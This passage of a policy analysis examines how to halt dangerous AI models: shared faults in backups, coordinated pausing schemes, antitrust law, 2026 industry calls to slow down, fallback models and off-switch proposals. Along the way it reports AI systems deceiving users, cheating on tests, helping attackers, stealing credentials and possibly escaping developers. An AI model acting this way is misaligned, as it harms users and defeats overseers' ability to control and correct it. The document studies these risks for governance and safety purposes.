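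*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two more encouraging experiments with AI-written software. In one, a majority vote among three versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, mixing models made the software more reliable, but the improvement was less than half of what it would have been if the failures had been independent.

These studies measure wrong answers, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily pose the same dangers. Two models can misread the same X-ray and still differ greatly in how often they deceive their users. Gray Swan's cheating rates, for example, varied widely between models. General figures on shared errors can't show whether a particular backup is safe, so someone has to test it for the fault that led to the halt.

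### Shared clouds and chips

A backup can also fail because it depends on the same equipment as the main model. The FSB considers specialised chips the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain, and cloud computing is also concentrated. In the UK survey, the three largest cloud companies accounted for about three quarters of financial firms' cloud use. Some of these companies also design chips and build models. A bank may have contracts with two AI developers without knowing that both run its requests in the same company's data centres.

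A shared weakness can cancel much of the benefit of a backup. Two models that are each unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or just under nine hours, will be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year if their outages are unrelated. But if half of each model's downtime comes from failures at a cloud company that both use, they will be down at the same time for more than four hours.

Routers can create the same problem. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through OpenRouter, so a fault there would have cut them off from most of the models at once. A company that reaches its backups through a router needs another way to reach at least one of them.

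A chip shortage would have a slower effect, by limiting how much extra work the remaining suppliers could take on after a halt. The FSB wants firms to look past their direct suppliers to the companies those suppliers depend on, but admits that these dependencies are among the hardest things to assess.

### Continuity of service, or of the danger

Supervisors' rules are meant to keep services running, and they rarely address whether a backup model has the same danger as the one it replaces. The FSB's indicators of substitutability cover price, performance, switching time and the number of suppliers, but not safety. The same report discusses misaligned AI systems, whose behaviour departs from what their developers or users intended, but the FSB treats them as a separate problem and says specific indicators are hard to identify.

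A bank's exit plan could work as designed and still defeat the purpose of a halt. Suppose an authority suspends a model because it can be tricked into approving fraudulent payments. The bank switches to its backup in ten minutes and meets every continuity target, but the backup has the same flaw and approves the same payments. A supervisor that measures only whether payments continued would count the switch as a success.

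Pressure to keep services running can also make it harder to halt a dangerous model later. The FSB points out that open-weight models reduce dependence on individual suppliers because firms can run them on their own machines. Some Japanese firms told their regulator that they used open-source models for this reason. If such a backup turns out to be dangerous, its developer cannot withdraw it, although a financial supervisor could still order a bank to stop using it.

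In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026) asked for comments on 12 proposed practices for financial firms that use AI. The practice on outside suppliers covers performance, transparency, data quality, the supply chain, concentration and business continuity, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. Other practices cover human oversight and assessing the risks of each use. A careful bank could combine these practices and examine its backup model as thoroughly as its main one, but the practices are voluntary.

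Two of the responses explain why good practice inside each firm may not be enough. EthicAI, a British company that assesses organisations' use of AI, argues in its *Response to Consultation* that firms may be able to replace a supplier but not the capability they rely on. Exit plans often assume that staff can go back to doing the work by hand, but after years of using AI they may have forgotten how, and this could happen across the whole sector at once. EthicAI suggests "AI-off" drills, in which a firm runs a critical process without AI to find out whether it still can.

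A drill like that tests manual work, the only backup that can't share a fault with another model. It would be most valuable for services such as emergency care and payments, where halting several models at once would do the most damage. Manual work is slower, so a hospital or bank would need to decide beforehand which patients or payments to handle first.

The other response comes from Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation. Its *Response to Consultation* argues that no firm can tell on its own whether its competitors use similar models in similar ways. The group wants supervisors to monitor concentration in models, data and suppliers across the sector and to run exercises involving many firms.

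Supervisors already have much of what they would need to prepare for a halt. If the registers of critical AI services also recorded each firm's backup, a supervisor could see how many banks planned to move to the same model and ask whether its supplier had enough capacity to serve them. The supervisor could also have the most common backups tested once on behalf of all banks, including for the faults that had led to earlier halts. Few banks could do that testing well alone, and none has much reason to pay for tests that would mostly protect its competitors.

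## Coordinated pausing, from the 2023 scheme to the labs' 2026 call to slow down

A bank with a good backup can give up a dangerous model quickly, but if the backup has the same dangerous ability, someone has to stop the backup too. Its developer could do so under a scheme two researchers worked out in 2023, in which every developer with a similar model stops when one of them finds a danger. In September 2026, leaders of four large AI companies publicly backed a slower pace of development. Six days later, some of their subscribers sued them for doing so.

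### Why one company's pause achieves little

A developer can deal alone with a danger specific to its own model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so that model's deceptive behavior never reached the public, regardless of what rivals did. If rivals' models will pose the same danger, a developer that pauses alone can delay it by at most the length of its lead.

Suppose laboratory A is about to build a model that can take over power grids, and laboratory B is two months behind. If A stops work for six months, B builds the first such model two months after A would have, and A ends up four months behind B. If B stops instead, A still builds the model on the original date.

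Anthropic accepts this reasoning in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

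Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard name for this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Felstead adds that each laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

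### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies accounted for this problem in their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

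Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and press the US government to act.

The logic is sound for a single company. If 72% of the harm would continue on other models anyway, as in the first example, a strict safeguard on one model prevents only the other 28%. But when every company reasons this way, each lowered standard gives the others grounds to lower theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level would slow this decline, but it would still tie OpenAI's standard to that of the least careful developer with a comparable model.

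Outside reviewers found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Anthropic had already set out its position by late June, in *When AI builds itself*. It expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had stopped. The older commitments had exceptions that applied when a rival was careless. The new promise takes effect only if the other leading developers verifiably stop, so a single one that refuses can release all the others from it.

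### The scheme of 2023

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tried to replace this mutual waiting with a rule. A failed safety test at one developer would stop work at all of them. The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to create biological weapons.
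2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it. The developer does the same with similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and holds back related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same measures with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and prepares controls on its use.
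5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

The third step sets the scheme apart from an ordinary recall because it closes off the substitutes. It does so only if the rule for identifying "similar" models picks out the right ones. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing architecture, size, training data and computing power, but leave the exact measures to later research.

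Those criteria describe how a developer built a model, but a user looking for a substitute cares about what it can do. In Anthropic's tests in June, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5. A rule based on size would have left Haiku available. It would be simpler to give every participant's models the test that the first model failed, and pause any that also fail it. Testing takes time, so developers might have to restrict the most likely substitutes first and lift the restrictions on any that pass.

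The scheme works best for dangers that different developers' models share, because a dangerous ability triggers it. Alaga and Schuett think developers could also use it with tests of a model's intentions, but that could do harm. If one developer's model deceives its users and another's doesn't, pausing both takes away the safe substitute.

The second and third steps can't work on open-weight models, so participants would have to agree never to release the parameters of their most advanced models. The two researchers set the danger threshold very high and expected pauses to be rare, but the commitment not to release parameters would apply all the time.

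### Four versions, from public pressure to law

The paper describes four ways to get developers to comply. The last column of the table gives Felstead's assessment of the risk of breaking US competition law.

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing under public pressure | Nobody officially; whistleblowers may help | Each developer | Low |
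| Contract between developers | The developers, with financial penalties | The developers together | High |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Lower than a direct contract, but still real |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator | Very low |

Alaga and Schuett liked voluntary pausing least, since any developer could ignore it. A contract to pause is stronger, but a developer could break it and pay the penalty. They thought a shared auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable, and wanted pausing to become a legal duty eventually. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could be the auditor, the group now called METR. It has since begun assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices, but a shared auditor would also need the right to alert Anthropic's rivals and tell them to stop.

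The paper reports a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. This shows support for the principle, but gives little indication of whether a company would pause because of another company's model.

### Four developers, one of them outside

Suppose developers A, B, C and D each have a model that can take over a water plant's control software, and criminals use all four equally. A, B and C have contracts with the same auditor, but D has refused to sign one. When A's model fails a test, the auditor alerts B and C, and all three block access to their models.

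This example again assumes that 80% of harmful use moves to whatever is still available and does 0.9 times as much harm there. Each developer's model starts with 25 of 100 units of harm.

| Who pauses | Harm that continues | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 75 + (25 × 0.72) = 93 | 7% |
| A, B and C | 25 + (75 × 0.72) = 79 | 21% |
| All four | 0 | 100% |

Together, the first three developers remove 21% of the harm, and D's participation would remove the other 79%, assuming that no open-weight model has the ability. While it stays out, D also gains many of the others' ordinary customers, which gives it a good reason not to join and gives B and C a reason to question their decision to join.

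D matters this much only because its model is as dangerous as the others. If D's model were a quarter as dangerous, the pause by A, B and C would remove about 74% of the harm. A scheme can therefore work without every AI company, as long as it includes the few whose models are nearly as good as the best.

Now suppose D doesn't have the ability yet but will in 60 days. A 30-day pause keeps the ability away from everyone, but during a 90-day pause D gets it first, leaving the careful developers 30 days behind a careless one. They will want to resume before that happens, so D in effect sets the maximum length of the pause, even though it never agreed to take part.

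The participants have few ways to put D under pressure. Alaga and Schuett expect public pressure once people know that other developers have stopped. They also suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms and cut off computing power. They advise participants not to retaliate against outsiders, because retaliation would increase the legal risk.

### Objections to the scheme

Alaga and Schuett admit that they have no empirical evidence for the benefits. They also discuss several ways the scheme could go wrong.

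A leading company might fail a test on purpose to make its competitors pause, and a company that is behind might do the same to catch up. "Coordinated Pausing" proposes making the tests transparent and protecting whistleblowers, since faking a danger would probably involve several teams. An outside auditor would help more, because the company would then have to deceive someone who runs the same test on every company.

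Developers might also keep improving their methods on small models during a pause and then apply all the improvements at once, causing a sudden jump in ability. The proposed remedy is to restrict that research too. This objection has become more serious since 2023. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. A pause that stopped only the biggest training runs would not stop much of that progress.

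Safety research raises a related difficulty because some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause and capping how much that work may improve a model's capabilities. That cap would be hard to enforce without somebody inside the company.

A developer could also train its model to pass the tests without making it any less dangerous. Keeping the questions secret and testing over a longer period would make this harder, but the developer would still stand to lose a lot of money if the model failed.

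Investors might withdraw their money from a company that promised to pause. The paper answers that if all the leading developers pause, investors have no better place to put their money, but this holds only if D is part of the scheme.

### How competition law treats a joint pause

A joint pause against a shared danger works only if customers can't switch to another supplier, but competition law exists to protect that choice. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

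A safety motive may not protect a coordinated pause from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause over a catastrophic danger, because the danger would threaten many people who never bought anything from the company. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits by individual states.

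Firm commitments, a duty to notify rivals, verification and penalties would make a pause effective, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an illegal agreement existed. The legal risk in the table is therefore high for a direct contract and low for voluntary pausing, which doesn't bind anyone.

Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not competition lawyers, suggest some precautions:

- Each developer makes its own commitment to pause without discussing it with the others.
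- An auditor or regulator passes on the news of a failed test, and a developer that has to tell others directly doesn't mention its plans to pause.
- Participants keep commercially sensitive information to themselves and never agree on prices.

These would help in the EU too, where Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. But under the auditor version, one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market. Felstead thinks a court could treat the separate contracts as one coordinated restraint.

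A statute requiring a pause would largely remove the antitrust problem, because labs that paused to obey it wouldn't be conspiring. Similarly, stock exchanges can halt trading at the same time because the SEC approves their common rules. Without a statute, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain in their guidance when a safety pause would get more lenient review. By June 2026, the agencies had opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors in general.

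Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of competition law may also deter laboratories from milder cooperation, such as testing models jointly or sharing safety information. According to the legal website Lawfare, Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on this.

### The calls to slow down

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 changed what people inside the companies were willing to say publicly. On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that eventually had 1,386 signatures. It described each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not commit anyone to using them. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive,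 Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

Amodei went further on 12 September, giving two reasons to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about that summer. The second was that he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents behaving as OpenAI's had at Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. But he argued that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

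His plan had three steps, and he committed Anthropic unconditionally only to the first:

| Step | Who has to take part |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's | Anthropic alone, though Amodei wanted governments to require it of others |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Leading developers in democratic countries, with government support |
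| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States, its allies and countries such as China |

The first step lets outsiders verify whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but does not itself slow anything down. Rivals would need this verification before they stopped too.

The replies came the same day. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, all publicly agreed with the proposals. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, quotes Musk's post, "Dario is right", which did not commit SpaceXAI to any action. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic processes, not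 any single laboratory or company, should decide the pace of AI. In practice, that makes a slowdown depend on government action as well as on what rivals do.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*. Nvidia earns money when laboratories keep training models.

Other critics liked the goal but distrusted the people proposing it. A freeze tends to favor whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was likely to produce the worst outcomes. But he noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares, and he questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

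### Washington's answer

The Trump administration did not take up the request for coordinated limits. In Parekh's summary, Washington first called the whole thing a hoax. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

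Amodei later welcomed the accord for recommending steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But none of the measures Mascellino lists would make one company stop when another finds a danger, so the accord does not change the prisoner's dilemma.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had defended the June order against Anthropic, responded the day after Amodei's essay. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down without asking for anything in return. He preferred letting people sue over defective products to making companies seek approval for new models. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

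Sacks is right that a company needs no permission to slow down by itself, but one company slowing down does little about a shared danger. Liability is also a weak substitute for coordination. It could make each company more careful with its own model, but a careful company would still have no assurance that the others were careful too, and no court can adequately compensate people for a large enough catastrophe.

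Sacks has long accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it uses safety rules to burden competitors. He raised the accusation again in October, when a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written was circulating in Congress. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but objected that it applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

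That is a fair criticism of the threshold, whatever Anthropic's motives. As computing gets cheaper, startups will cross a fixed threshold that once only frontier models reached. Raising it wouldn't necessarily help. Kaplan's December paper discloses that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have exempted some of the models a pause is meant to cover. A rule for pausing needs to be based on a measure of what models can do, and developers would have to agree on that measure before any of their models failed it.

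### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all such subscribers in the United States. According to Huamani, they claim that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely on 12 September, to slow down, and that the agreement would make the subscriptions worth less. They cite the employees' statement from July as evidence of earlier coordination.

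The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down alone, but they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't oppose the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs therefore don't object to the two options with the least legal risk in the earlier table, pausing alone and lobbying for a law.

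To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement with one another, and not just that they each agreed with the same essay. Amodei had asked the government to mediate or "at least enable" talks between laboratories, which suggests that he thought negotiations hadn't started. But he proposed limits on progress and three competitors endorsed the proposal within hours, which a plaintiff could describe as an offer and an acceptance. Either way, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing how long a pause might last.

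Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an antitrust exemption for the AI industry and call its request for one "a ruse". Felstead, who is much more sympathetic to joint pauses, also opposes a general exemption. He wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies from using it to cover ordinary collusion.

### Anthropic's waiting period

Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes that US law require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities. Parekh explains that the testing rule would let the government or licensed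 testers block a model's training as well as its release. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The speed limit would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to help build the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen it.

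Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Amodei's offer almost too inadequate for words. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 85 km/h.

The numbers partly support him. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that Claude will take six more generations after full self-improvement begins to reach the abilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

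The delay to Anthropic's research would be shorter than the wait, because its researchers can go on using the previous Claude and the new model can still do safety and security work. METR found in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If so, even 14 days with no AI help would set the company back only about a week. The delay would grow if models took over more of the research, which is when the limit is supposed to matter.

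Anthropic wants the law to impose on everyone a wait at least four times as long as the one it will accept alone. This gap, between 14 days and 60, looks like an example of the unilateral-pause problem.

Acting alone, Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which had helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. A lone pause can clearly be worthwhile for a company trying to make its own laboratory safer, as it was for OpenAI in the summer.

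Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after falling below their issue price the week before. This is weak evidence, from only one morning of trading, against the fear that shareholders would punish any company that slowed down.

### China, open-weight models and the width of a pause

The four companies that backed Amodei's proposal in September, including his own, are all American or American-owned. In the four-developer example, they correspond to A, B and C, and the Chinese laboratories to D.

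Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the risk that a pause would let China catch up. They expected pauses to be too short to matter, US export controls to keep advanced chips scarce in China, and fear of the Communist Party to discourage Chinese companies from building frontier language models. The last prediction was wrong, since Chinese companies built most of the open-weight models that were popular on OpenRouter in 2026. The export controls remain, and Amodei wants to tighten them so that American companies can slow down.

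Whether a pause is short enough depends on the size of the American lead. According to Parekh, Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months at most. In December, Raschka estimated a gap of 93 days between the best closed models and an open-weight model from China's Moonshot. The estimates may differ partly because closed laboratories have stronger models they haven't released.

If American companies adopted a 90-day wait for every generation, Chinese companies didn't, and each wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, the American lead would be almost gone after one generation on Raschka's figure and would last two to four generations on Amodei's. Each wait would actually delay progress by less than 90 days, so the lead would last longer, but it would still eventually disappear if only American companies waited.

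If Moonshot ignored a pause but kept its model private, the Chinese government could still order it to stop later. If Moonshot published the model's parameters, nobody could recall them. A pause to contain a dangerous ability therefore has to cover every developer that might publish a model with that ability, and cover them before they publish.

People who want a slowdown disagree about whether to begin with domestic or international rules. According to one comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*, the effort "works only if it is done internationally". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the same group had earlier proposed international coordination first. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also comparatively optimistic about domestic rules, though fairly pessimistic overall.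 Formal treaties would go furthest, but the White House has already taken a smaller step by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised in his November essay. A similar hotline could carry the warning in the third step of the 2023 scheme, but the developers who received it would still have to stop.

Until Chinese developers also pause, an American pause can keep a capability from becoming widely available only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about three months for general capability and six to seven months for hacking. That is enough time to repair a safeguard or fix the most exposed software, but much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wanted for safety research.

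## Designs meant to keep both: safe fallback models and a switch on shared computing

If every provider with a dangerous model pauses, customers can't switch to an equally dangerous one, but they may have no good alternative. Two proposals are meant to keep services running while still making a halt effective. Under "safe fallback", each provider keeps a weaker, tested model ready to take over when the provider switches off a dangerous one. The other proposal puts an off switch on the data centres and chips that competing models share, so that one decision can halt all of them.

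### How a fallback takes over

Suppose a bank uses a provider's newest model to watch its network for break-ins, and the provider learns that some copies of the model have begun helping attackers. The provider notifies the bank and immediately sends the bank's requests to an older model, using instructions the two companies have already written and tested for it. The bank puts security staff on call because the older model will miss more break-ins. The provider tightens its filters, looks for the cause, and brings the newer model back only after fixing the problem. A regulator would require providers to prepare and rehearse these steps for important uses.

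A router switches to a rival provider only when requests fail. If a provider sends a halted model's requests to a safe fallback, they keep succeeding, and the work stays with that provider on a model that somebody has checked. Anthropic already does this for single requests by sending those that Fable 5 blocks to Opus 4.8.

The earlier formulas suggest how much a safe fallback could matter. Suppose the newest models from several providers share a fault that does harm during ordinary use, such as a tendency for agents to steal passwords to finish a task. With the first example's figures, a halt without a fallback removes 28% of both the harm and the value. Now suppose that 70% of use stays on a fallback that is 0.05 times as dangerous and 0.8 times as useful, and the other 30% goes to rivals' models, which are again 0.9 times as dangerous and useful. The remaining harm is (0.7 × 0.05) + (0.3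 × 0.9), or about 31%. The halt then removes 69% of the harm and 17% of the value.

Safe fallback works less well against misuse, because a criminal has no reason to stay on the weaker model. If 95% of harmful use moves to rivals and 5% stays, the halt removes only about 14% of the harm. Safe fallback is therefore mainly a remedy for models that misbehave on their own.

### Backup generators and their limits as a precedent

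Regulators already require hospitals to have backup power, and banks' resolution plans serve a similar purpose. Software companies routinely return to an earlier version when an update goes wrong. In early 2024, GPT-4 began giving users nonsensical answers, and OpenAI took about seven hours to fix it. A tested fallback model could have served users for most of that time.

Sienicki and Sienicki add that a shutdown is less disruptive when staff still know how to do the work and transitions have been rehearsed. But they warn that extra copies of a hazardous process make it harder to stop.

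An older model from the same company may well have the fault that got the newer one halted, unlike a backup generator, which can't have the fault that cut off the mains. In June, Opus 4.8 shared the danger described in Amazon's report with Fable 5, so it would have been useless as a fallback for that danger. It might have been a good fallback for the larger danger officials feared.

### Who would certify the fallback

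Someone has to verify that the fallback can do the job and that it doesn't have the dangerous trait, which require different skills. A hospital regulator can judge whether an older model still sorts emergency cases acceptably, but probably not whether the model would deceive its monitors. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States already test leading models and are better placed to judge that. A provider shouldn't certify its own fallback, since it would lose customers by admitting that the older model is faulty too.

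A certificate issued in advance can cover only the faults testers know about. When a new fault causes a halt, they need to test the fallback for that fault too, ideally within hours. For some services it would be safer to fall back on people, or on a narrow model built for one task, which has fewer abilities that could go wrong.

The certificate would also go out of date as models improve. If testers found a fault that had spread through several generations, the last sound model might be years old and much weaker than what customers were used to.

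### What it costs, and whether customers would stay

The chips for a fallback model may cost less than expected, because a provider that switches off its newest model can load the fallback onto the machines that were running it. A rival taking in the same customers would need spare machines of its own, and these can be scarce, as they were when OpenAI closed sign-ups in September. Only services that can't wait a few minutes, such as self-driving cars, need a second model loaded and idle all the time.

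Testing and upkeep would probably be the larger burden. Customers would have the same work as with any other backup, and providers, which now retire old versions, would have to keep at least one in working order. A rule that applied only to the most cautious companies would make caution more burdensome.

Many of Fable 5's users seem to have accepted a weaker Claude model in June, which is encouraging, but hardly anyone had come to depend on Fable 5. A software company whose product stopped working well on the older model would have good reason to switch providers, particularly if its rivals' customers were getting better results from another provider's model.

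If only 30% of use in the earlier example stayed on the fallback and the rest went to rivals, the halt would remove about 36% of the harm instead of 69%. A safe fallback therefore gives the most time when the best alternatives are only slightly better than it, or when rivals have to fall back too, which requires somebody with power over all of them.

### A switch on what the models share

Some shared layers are quite narrow. An agent needs passwords and access keys to act in a company's systems, and Axios describes a Salesforce product, Agent Kill Switch, that blocks these credentials. An operator can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The block should work whichever model is directing the agent, including a backup that a router has just switched to, but it protects only systems that accept those credentials.

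Every model needs computing power, and the best-developed proposals for a switch on it come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers think that AI much more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) defines an "Off Switch" as the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the switch before agreeing on whether to use it.

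The proposed switch would have several levels, which could differ in how long a halt lasts and what it covers. A full halt would have three stages. The first would deal with an emergency, such as a model that has escaped from its developer. The second would be a pause of months to years, giving governments time to work out a more durable arrangement. A moratorium lasting years or decades could follow. Governments could skip the first stage by acting before an emergency occurred.

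Barnett and Scher say nobody has a detailed design yet. One of their roughly 400 research questions was whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow. The June order answered a small part of that question by showing that the government could at least get two models switched off in an evening.

### What governments would need, and how much of it exists

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that could contribute to a halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* and grade how ready the technology is for each. They found no technical obstacle to 15, while 12 needed significant work and 8 had no working prototype.

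| Area | No technical obstacle | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Track shipments; inspect and monitor data centres | Move chips into declared data centres | Chips that verify their own location |
| Chip factories | Detect new factories; verify that a factory has closed | Restrict equipment and materials; inspect factories | Verify that new chips contain agreed controls |
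| How people use chips | Limits on training computation; controls at data centres | Define dangerous abilities; choose which data centres to monitor; chips that run models but can't train them | Controls in chips or software; limits on consumer computers |
| What developers do | Reporting; outside tests; whistleblowers; espionage | Safety inspections; in-house auditors | AI systems that act as auditors |
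| Spread of models | Access for approved users; limits on open-weight release | Security for parameters and methods | Models tied to certain hardware or resistant to retraining |
| Research | Track key researchers; rules against models doing AI research | Ban and monitor certain research | None listed |

A government can already find a large data centre and cut its power, but most of the more precise measures aren't ready. For example, it can't yet rely on chips to block one kind of work and allow another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that unplugging a whole data centre also stops any important non-AI services in the building, so operators should house AI chips separately.

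Technical readiness is also only part of the problem. Limiting open-weight releases is technically easy, for example, but Washington has decided against a ban.

At least one grade may be out of date. Location checks have become a key proposal for enforcing US export controls on chips, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The chip industry's association publicly called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But a congressman said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could carry out such checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

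Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act, which includes these checks, to this year's defence bill. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism would show whether somebody had diverted a chip, but it wouldn't have to be able to turn the chip off.

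Barnett and colleagues think that stopping a dangerous AI in an emergency is fairly straightforward as long as it runs only in data centres, but they doubt that anyone could stop one that had spread to personal computers. They suggest studying last resorts such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid, which gives an idea of the damage a late halt might do.

### The treaty proposed to go with the switch

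Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops AI from becoming more capable but lets people keep using the AI they have. Most services would therefore continue without needing a fallback.

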